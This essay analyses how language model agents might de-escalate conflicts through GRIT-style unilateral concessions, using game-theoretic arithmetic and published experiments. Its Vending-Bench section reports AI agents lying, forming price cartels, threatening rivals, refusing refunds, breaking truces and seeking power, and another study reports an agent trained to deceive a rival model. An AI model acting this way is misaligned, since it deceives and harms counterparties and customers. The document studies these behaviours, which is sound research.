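How often an agent forgives does not show whether its opponent will believe a conciliatory move. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this as a problem of reassurance. He found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. A concession is informative only if it carries more risk than an exploiter would accept to appear trustworthy, but no more than a trustworthy player would accept.

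Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Trustworthy player earns | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the other player cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only this player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

The trustworthy player likes mutual cooperation best, while the exploiter would rather defect against a cooperator. Neither knows the other's type. They play a trial round and then a main round, and the trial's payoffs are the ones above multiplied by s, the size of the trial.

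Suppose that trustworthy players cooperate in the main round only with someone who cooperated in the trial. An exploiter who cooperates in the trial gives up 33 cents times s, whatever the other player does, but gains 67 cents in the main round if the other player is trustworthy. If t is the probability that the other player is trustworthy, faking cooperation in the trial is profitable on average whenever s is below 2t.

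The trustworthy player's sum is different. Cooperating in the trial gains it 33 cents times s if the other player is trustworthy and loses the same amount if not, and it opens the way to an extra 67 cents in the main round with another trustworthy player. The risk is worth taking as long as s(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. The two conditions leave a range of trial sizes that separate the types:

| Trust before the trial | Faking stops paying above | Trustworthy players stop risking it above |
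|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | No limit |

A concession of suitable size always exists, which is Kydd's main argument against pessimists about international cooperation. But when trust is low, the range of suitable sizes is narrow, and a party that misjudges how suspicious the other is can easily miss it. Osgood's small opening steps can also be too small. At 10 per cent trust, a concession worth a twentieth of the main stake would prove nothing, because an exploiter would make it too.

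Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. As predicted, trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the main round after a medium-sized trial. With the smallest trial, at a fifth of the main stake, fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated were trustworthy, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. With the largest, at twice the main stake, nearly 85 per cent were. But people cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one in three chance of being trustworthy, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the main round even after medium-sized trials.

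Kydd's trustworthy player does not exist in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where every player earns more by exploiting a cooperator. In that game, an opponent acts as if it were trustworthy only because of the prospect of later rounds. Whether a language model agent is trustworthy may depend on its instructions, though an agent told to find a fair settlement and one told to win may make the same small concession.

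The kind of concession matters as well as its size. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided gesture gives the opponent four times what the giver loses, which makes it attractive to exploit. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* draws on a model of gifts as costly signals in which inefficiency is useful. If the giver sacrifices a lot but the gift is worth little to the recipient, an exploiter gains little by inviting it. A company that pays for an independent inspection of its own agent, for example, shows good faith without giving its rival much.

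### An illustrative GRIT policy

The following untested policy illustrates how Osgood's rules might look as an algorithm. It starts in mutual defection, assumes that the players can exchange messages, and has a budget of three points.

1. **Announce.** State the aim of ending the conflict and say that the agent will cooperate in the next round. Invite the opponent to do the same, and warn that the agent will answer exploitation.
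2. **Take a limited step.** Cooperate in that round, whatever the opponent has replied.
3. **Observe.** If the opponent cooperated, go to 4. If it defected, subtract 1 from the budget and cooperate for one more round, since an opponent that copies the last move can only respond a round late. If it defects again, subtract another 1 and go to 5.
4. **Extend.** Keep cooperating for as long as the opponent does. If it defects, subtract 1 and go to 5.
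5. **Retaliate or pause.** Defect for three rounds and explain why. Then return to 1.
6. **Stop.** As soon as the budget reaches 0, make no more unilateral steps. Copy the opponent's last move from then on, and report the conflict to a person.

The agent loses 1 point for each unanswered step, so allowing three such steps limits its total loss to 3 points, however the opponent behaves. The limit still holds after the agent begins copying the opponent, because it then cooperates only after a round in which the opponent cooperated, and such a round gives it at least 2 points more than mutual defection.

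A conciliatory step can gain far more points than it loses. If 20 rounds remain after the step, lasting cooperation adds 40 points, so a step that loses 1 point is worth taking if the chance of lasting reciprocation exceeds 2.5 per cent. If the attempt continues for a second round, that chance must exceed about 5 per cent. With only three rounds left, it must exceed about 17 per cent for a single step to be worthwhile.

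Osgood did not say how many unanswered steps are enough, but the same reasoning gives an estimate. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the opponent is willing to make peace, and that a willing opponent responds to each step half the time. The chance that the next step succeeds starts at 10 per cent, then falls to 5.6 per cent after one failure, 2.9 after two and 1.5 after three. If about 20 rounds remain, the third step is just worth taking and a fourth is not. A higher initial estimate of the opponent's willingness would justify more steps.

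If the opponent reacts as in Pruitt and Nowak's model, which allows for "runaway de-escalation" once a pair has crossed the threshold, a fixed budget may run out one step short of that threshold. Where concessions can vary in size, it may be better to use the last of the budget on one larger step than on another small one.

If cooperation begins, later steps can be larger without putting the agent behind. Suppose the stakes double at each step, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Compared with mutual defection, a reciprocated step gains the agent 2 points per unit of size, and a betrayed step loses it 1 point per unit. An exploiter can still cooperate until the stakes are high, as Kydd's model predicts, but if it betrays the agent at size 8, the agent loses 8 points after gaining 14 from the three earlier steps.

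### A cleverer exploiter

The budget limits the agent's loss, but it does not by itself make exploitation unattractive. An opponent can defect on the agent's opening step, cooperate once so that the agent extends the truce, and then defect again, earning 5, 3 and 5 points. If the agent had no budget and started over immediately after each betrayal, the opponent could repeat this sequence forever and average 4.33 points a round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

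Retaliation adds rounds in which both sides earn 1. With two such rounds after each betrayal, the opponent averages 3, so exploitation breaks even. The policy retaliates for three rounds because that lowers the opponent's average to 2.67, which makes exploitation a loss. The agent itself averages 1 over each cycle, the same as in mutual defection, because the one round of cooperation makes up for the two rounds of exploitation.

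With the budget in place, this opponent also runs out of conciliatory steps to exploit. It uses two points of the budget in its first cycle and the last point at the start of the second. If it keeps defecting after that, it earns 34 points over 20 rounds, compared with 60 from steady cooperation. An opponent that cares about its own total and expects the match to last should therefore prefer to cooperate.

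### Where the protection fails

That conclusion depends on the opponent caring about its own total. In a contest that rewards relative gain, one unanswered conciliatory step puts the agent 5 points behind, and three put it 15 behind. Lasting cooperation afterwards earns both sides the same, so it never closes the gap. The agent therefore risks falling behind with no chance of a relative gain, as in Payne's contest for territory. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that extortionate strategies do very well head to head but poorly in large, evolving populations, where generous strategies replace them. A conciliatory agent is therefore better placed when its developer judges it by its total over many partners than when it has to beat one rival.

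Irreversible concessions make an agent exceed its loss budget. An agent that gives up its administrator rights on a shared machine, for example, may be unable to retaliate for the rest of the dispute. Suppose a concession commits the agent to cooperate for 20 rounds. If the opponent never reciprocates, the agent loses 20 points instead of 1, and the chance of reciprocation needed to make the concession worthwhile rises from 2.5 per cent to 33 per cent. A cooperative opponent also has no reason to keep cooperating, because it could earn 5 points a round by defecting without punishment.

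Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that most known ways for a state to show peaceful intentions also leave it more vulnerable, which discourages even honest states from using them. He adds that a rising power has good reason to cooperate while weak and show its real aims later. An agent could likewise keep a truce until it has finished a program that locks its rival out. Three rounds of retaliation would not deter this betrayal if it ended the contest.

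An opponent that knows the budget can wait for the last offer. If the policy made its three steps one after another, the opponent could ignore two of them, earn 10 points instead of 6, and respond to the third. The three-round pause makes this unprofitable, since the opponent then earns 13 points over five rounds instead of the 15 it would have earned by cooperating. But the pause does not help near the end of a match. With two or three rounds left, exploiting every step offered earns more than cooperating. Osgood's rules require an agent to announce its steps but not how many it is willing to make, so it could keep its budget secret or vary it at random. An opponent might still discover a secret budget, since the winning exploiter in the MIT negotiation contest got its opponents to reveal the worst terms they would accept.

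Running many copies of one policy multiplies the loss. If an opponent exploits three conciliatory steps from each of 1,000 copies, the copies lose 3,000 points in total and the opponent gains 12,000. The opponent can also practise on some copies before meeting the others. The copies therefore need a shared record of who has exploited them and a shared budget for each opponent. These work only if an opponent cannot return under a new name.

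Copies that learn can also fail together. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners that kept adjusting how often they reciprocated and forgave, each in the direction that most increased its own payoff. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When their rates varied, slow learners continued to reciprocate while the others became less forgiving, and the population moved to generous tit-for-tat. In this model, cooperating more raises a learner's payoff only if its partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The difference must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives. Cooperating more therefore does not raise a learner's payoff against a partner that forgives almost everything or one that never cooperates. Language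 models do not learn in this simple way, but a company that updates every copy of its agent on the same experience may lose the variation that protected cooperation in the simulation.

### The price of retaliating by mistake

The measures that deter exploiters cause large losses when the agent punishes an error. The table compares the exploiter's average payoff with the loss from one mistaken defection between two cooperators, assuming that both defect throughout the retaliation and then cooperate again.

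| Rounds of retaliation | Exploiter's average per round | Average loss to each player from one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 10.5 |

If each player errs in one move out of a hundred, three rounds of retaliation lower each player's score by about 0.12 points a round, four times as much as two generous players lose. Assuming that peace follows is also optimistic. Pruitt's one-sided vision applies to an agent's accounts too, so each side may record its own defections as retaliation and the other's as betrayal. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, who believed that before 1914 each side had read the other's arms purchases as hostile and that this intensified the arms race.

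Errors also use up the budget. An opponent that defects only by accident, once in 100 rounds, exhausts a budget of three in about 300 rounds. The agent then copies every move, and the next accident starts the retaliation echo. One remedy is to restore one unit of the budget, up to the original three, after every ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Those ten rounds earn the agent 20 points more than mutual defection would, which is enough to cover the risk. An exploiter that cooperates for ten rounds, defects once and accepts three rounds of retaliation averages 2.71 points per round, less than it would earn by cooperating throughout.

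Where moves vary in harshness, the agent can also limit the strength of its retaliation. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) proposes a response that grows with the opponent's deviation up to a fixed maximum and depends on an average of recent behaviour instead of the last move alone. The cap prevents the runaway growth in Richardson's equations, and averaging softens the reaction to a single misread act. In simulations across 15,625 combinations of settings, the model met the target for punishing defection every time and the target for forgiveness in 88 per cent of cases. The simulations tested whether the model behaved as intended, but not whether an opponent could exploit it.

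With averaging, an opponent with a good record can defect once and provoke only a mild response. Pant and Yu also multiply the response by the agent's trust in its partner, so an agent with little trust reacts weakly to cooperation. In a conflict that has destroyed trust, such an agent would hardly respond to the first steps of a GRIT policy.

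## Attempts to build de-escalation into language model agents

Researchers have tried to make agents follow a conciliatory policy by writing it into the prompt, picking an instruction for each turn of the conversation, training the model to behave that way, and restricting the messages that agents can exchange. The main prompting experiment measured escalation but had no opponent that tried to exploit the calmer agents. The most thorough training experiment included such opponents, but its games did not begin with a conflict.

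### Prompts and settings

In the 14-day wargame of Rivera and colleagues, models other than GPT-4 showed little de-escalation, even in runs that began peacefully. Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, for all eight countries. They ran each version ten times, always from the peaceful opening. Action scores ranged from −2 for a conciliatory action, such as opening peace talks, to 60 for a nuclear attack.

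Researchers tried two interventions that need no technical training. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation, for instance that adversaries may see offensive weapons as a threat. Two others made the model write private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its aims against the risk of provoking others or about de-escalation.

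| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private thoughts on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about conflict spirals did much less than making it write about how to avoid one. With the de-escalation prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent, and nuclear attacks fell to zero from about six in the original version's ten simulations.

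The countries still escalated with the de-escalation prompt. On the last day, their average score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt. This 42 per cent reduction was smaller than the 57 per cent reduction over the whole game, so the prompt's effect may have been wearing off. A longer game would show whether hostility levelled out or kept rising.

Elbaum and Panter call Mistral-7B a hard test because its developers did less than others to train it against harmful answers, but it may have been an easy test of lowering the temperature. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most probable action more consistently, which helps if that action is mild and hostile actions are only occasional. A model whose most probable action is hostile would become more reliably hostile. Elbaum and Panter note that models in an earlier benchmark differed widely in how readily they escalated, even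 at a temperature of 0.

All eight countries received each intervention together, so the experiment does not show whether one calm country would pacify the other seven or lose ground to them. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the wargame also does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have looked like a success. In Payne's nuclear game, where restraint led to loss of territory, models also reasoned at length before each move and never made a concession.

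*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) describes a one-sided version of the prompting approach. Only the assistant has instructions based on nonviolent communication, a method of stating observations and needs without blame. A second model plays an upset user, and a judge rates the change in the user's hostility from −2 (new hostility or a refusal to talk) to +2 (joint problem-solving). This is the right measure for a unilateral initiative because it depends on how the other side responds.

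Three different models played the user, and the larger ones held on more firmly to the original grievance and were harder to calm. A gentle prompt that works on a small simulated opponent may therefore fail on a more capable one. The simulated users also had nothing to gain by pretending to stay angry, whereas an agent bargaining over a refund does. The rating does not count what the assistant gave away to calm the user.

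### Choosing a strategy during the conversation

A fixed prompt gives an agent the same instructions whether the conversation is friendly or hostile. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a new instruction for the agent at every turn. One of the twelve options is GRIT. The others include tit-for-tat, active listening, trading concessions on different issues, and pressing the other side with the threat of a better offer elsewhere.

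Li and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to learn which is best while playing. In the adversarial version, the payouts can change at any time, as they do in a conversation when the other side adapts. At each turn, the system works as follows:

1. It converts the conversation so far, and the agent's character description combined with each of the twelve instructions, into lists of numbers.
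2. A small neural network uses these to predict the reward that each instruction would bring.
3. The system multiplies each instruction's running score by 0.9 and adds the new prediction, so older evidence gradually loses weight.
4. It picks an instruction at random, with probability proportional to e^(10S), where S is the instruction's running score before the latest prediction.
5. The language model writes its message with that instruction added to its character description.
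6. Another language model rates the result, and the small network learns from the rating. The agent's own language model never changes.

The random choice keeps the system exploring and is meant to stop an opponent from exploiting a fixed pattern. But this protection weakens as the network's preference for one instruction grows. If the network rates one instruction 0.01 higher than another at every turn, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 19 turns the system is only about 2.4 times as likely to pick it as the other. With a lead of 0.05, it is about 75 times as likely, and an opponent could anticipate its behaviour.

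Li and colleagues tested the system on Sotopia, a set of 90 role-played situations in which two agents have private goals. On the 14 hardest, the average overall score rose from 3.02 without instructions to 3.53, compared with 3.43 for the best rival method. Most of the gain came from the judge's score for the relationship between the characters, which rose from 1.32 to 2.43 on a scale from −5 to 5. The agents also got closer to their own goals, with that score rising from 6.52 to 7.11 out of 10, so they did not improve the relationship by giving up what they wanted. Over all 90 situations, the overall score rose less, from 3.62 to 3.89.

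Both agents used the system in these tests. When Li and colleagues gave it to only one agent, the scores were lower. None of the opponents had been trained or told to exploit a conciliator, although some of the twelve instructions recommend bluffing and pressure.

The GRIT instruction tells an agent in a deadlock to "announce and execute a small, unilateral conciliatory step", to invite a response without demanding one, and to cooperate more if the other side does. It includes several of Osgood's rules but omits his general statement of a new policy and his advice to continue when the other side does not respond. It mentions retreating from an exploiter but does not mention retaliation. On the next turn, the system can also replace GRIT with the instruction recommending pressure, which would break Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with threats.

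In an appendix, Li and colleagues rank the instructions by average final score across 900 pairings of an agent with a strategy. GRIT accounts for 58 of these and averages 3.90, compared with 3.79 for no strategy and 4.00 for the two best instructions. It did about as well as two very different approaches, tit-for-tat (3.92) and pressing the other side (3.88). These averages don't test GRIT, however, because the system chose the instructions to suit the conversation and may have picked GRIT more often in deadlocks, where any strategy would score worse.

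Li and colleagues also credit GRIT with helping to end a deadlock in which a homeowner wants a relative's partner to move out and the partner wants to stay. Without instructions, the two repeat themselves until time runs out. With the system, the homeowner suggests a short extension, and the partner then promises to start looking for a new place and asks for a couple more weeks. It is doubtful that this example shows GRIT, because the partner's concession responds to one the homeowner had just made. The instruction printed beside the partner's promise in the paper's illustration is also about trading on different priorities, and does not mention announcing a step.

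### Training agents to reciprocate

Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that this teaches models to exploit each other when each copy is rewarded only for its own result. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, and all ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training.

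The most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, depending on a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands. Players average 50 points each per round if they are honest and always give the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if both always demand everything. The greedily trained agents told the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

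To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called advantage alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training strengthens an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage alignment adds a term for the opponent. Leaving out the discounting of distant rounds, the weight on an action is

A₁ + β × P × A₂,

where A₁ is the agent's own advantage from the action, A₂ is the opponent's, P is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term.

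Suppose β is 1 and an action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 4, as cooperating with a defector does in the earlier payoff table. If the agent has been doing well, with P = 1, the weight is −1 + 4 = 3, and training makes the action more likely. If it has been doing badly, with P = −1, the weight is −1 − 4 = −5, and training makes the action less likely. So the agent learns to be generous to opponents who have treated it well.

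Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way eight times from different random starting points, then paired the trained agents with cooperators and defectors. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named player's points first. In the other game, the players divide several kinds of item without exchanging messages.

| Pairing | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
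|---|---|---|
| Two aligned agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Aligned agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against a defector, the aligned agent earned only 0.5 to 1.3 points a round less than it would have by defecting from the start. Exploiting the agent was also unprofitable, since a defector earned less against it than a cooperator did. The budget and rounds of retaliation in the earlier loss calculations were meant to secure this property, which the model here learned from experience.

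Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to a low level of reasoning, the new agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against a fixed aligned agent, the new agent found no such advantage and learned to cooperate. This is the strongest test of exploitation in any of these studies, because the new agent could search for weaknesses that the researchers had not thought of.

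Prompting did not achieve the same result. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play in the style of tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the other two games. A developer who writes GRIT into a prompt could have the same problem, because the agent has to work out for itself which unlabeled moves count as cooperation or betrayal.

Two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. The method also requires the other agents' rewards during training, which a company would not normally have for a competitor's agent.

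The aligned agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, so a conciliator that never retaliated would lose out to them. In Trust-and-Split, a defector earned 50.6 points against a cooperator, hardly more than the 49.9 that cooperators earned with each other. Because the temptation to exploit was so small, cooperation may be easier to learn there than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

It is also unclear whether an aligned agent would end a feud. In one match that Piche and colleagues reproduce, the aligned agent punished a greedy opponent and returned to cooperation after the opponent did. An aligned agent might not make the first move, because after a run of bad rounds the formula discourages actions that help the opponent, unless they bring the agent a large enough benefit later. The matches also contained no accidental defections, so they do not show whether two aligned agents would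 fall into the retaliation echo.

Advantage alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other side learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), shaping agents guided their opponents toward cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, but in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and two other games they steered their opponents into outcomes that maximised the shapers' own payoffs. A conciliatory agent that keeps learning while in use could therefore learn to accept exploitation.

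### When training against exploitation backfires

Training an agent to resist exploitation can also make it more hostile. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that it trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

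The behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. Anderson links the training to misconduct in the Arena, including lying, forming illegal cartels, threatening rivals and refusing refunds, and says these behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

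Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs found no cases of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.8 also became easier to exploit. Anthropic says that it fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals with other agents. In the single-player version, where each business starts with $500, the final balances were:

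| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic removed the business training and the training against adversarial agents together, and the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot show which kind of training caused the threats, or whether either did so alone. Learning to maximise profit could explain the cartels and unpaid refunds without training against adversaries.

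The Arena's instructions probably contributed too. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company, quotes a version used with Mythos Preview, in which the agents were told that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. Agents that could all have made money therefore had to compete to survive, which left as little room for conciliation as Payne's nuclear game. An early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive in the Arena than Opus 4.6, and made one competitor dependent on it.

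Later models still showed some of this behaviour. In five Arena runs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

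The broken truces matter most for GRIT because they show an agent agreeing to stop competing and then breaking the agreement. The counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model entered. The truces also seem to have been part of price-fixing schemes, so breaking one may have helped customers. An agent that cannot tell a cartel from a settlement could be too trusting of cartels and too hostile to settlements. None of the training described here teaches agents the difference.

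### Rules for the messages

A company can change the channel an agent negotiates through instead of changing the agent. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) made agents send formal offers, counter-offers, acceptances and rejections instead of free text. In one version, software also checked each message before delivering it and repaired any that broke the rules.

The formal messages raised the agreement rate from about 97 to 100 per cent for one model and from about 93 to 100 per cent for the other. With 30 negotiations per condition, these gains amount to one and two extra agreements, which could be chance. The main measures did not include escalation, and no opponent was set up to exploit the agents.

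The study's auction is a reason not to rely on rules alone. It was designed so that every bidder did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to them. One model did so in all 30 auctions, while the other did so in only one, although it usually came close.

A checking layer could still help a conciliator by holding it to its announced steps, though nobody seems to have tested this. The opponent would not need to trust the conciliator to follow through. For example, the layer could release a disputed loading slot at the announced time without a further decision by either agent.

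### The experiment that would test GRIT directly

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model agent that follows a complete GRIT policy against another agent. The spontaneous truces on Anthropic's shared server most resembled such a test, but nobody controlled which agent moved first. Existing methods would be enough to build a proper test.

The game should have several levels of harshness, as Betz's six-choice game does. Both players should be able to gain from peace, and neither should know which round is last. The researchers would first provoke a conflict and wait until both sides had been hostile for several rounds, then copy the match and continue each copy under a different policy. Researchers cannot do this with people, who remember what they did the first time.

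| Policy after the copy | What a comparison with full GRIT would show |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Whether GRIT reduces hostility at all |
| Tit-for-tat with equally friendly messages | Whether one-sided steps add anything to communication |
| GRIT's moves without messages | Whether the announcements matter |
| GRIT without retaliation | Whether retaliation prevents exploitation, and whether it prolongs the conflict |
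| Cooperation in every round | Whether GRIT's caution is worth its cost |

A program should make the conciliator's moves in one set of matches, and a model prompted with the same rules should make them in another. If the program succeeds and the model fails, the policy is sound but the model cannot follow it. In some matches, the software should also change a few moves at random to test whether the policy still works when moves are made by accident.

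The opponents should be models from different companies, to avoid the problems of self-play. Some should be told to reach a fair settlement, some to earn as much as possible, and some to finish ahead of the other side. The most demanding opponent would be an agent trained against the fixed GRIT policy, as Piche and colleagues trained one against their own policy. If that agent learned to cooperate, the GRIT policy would have passed a much harder test than facing any scripted defector.

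The researchers should record how harsh the opponent is after each step and how much the conciliator loses before the opponent responds. They should also continue the match after the GRIT policy ends, since its advantage in Lindskold and Collins's experiment had disappeared by the last rounds. If GRIT restored peace in 40 per cent of conflicts and friendly tit-for-tat in 30 per cent, about 360 independent matches per policy would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Running both policies on copies of the same conflicts could reduce that number.
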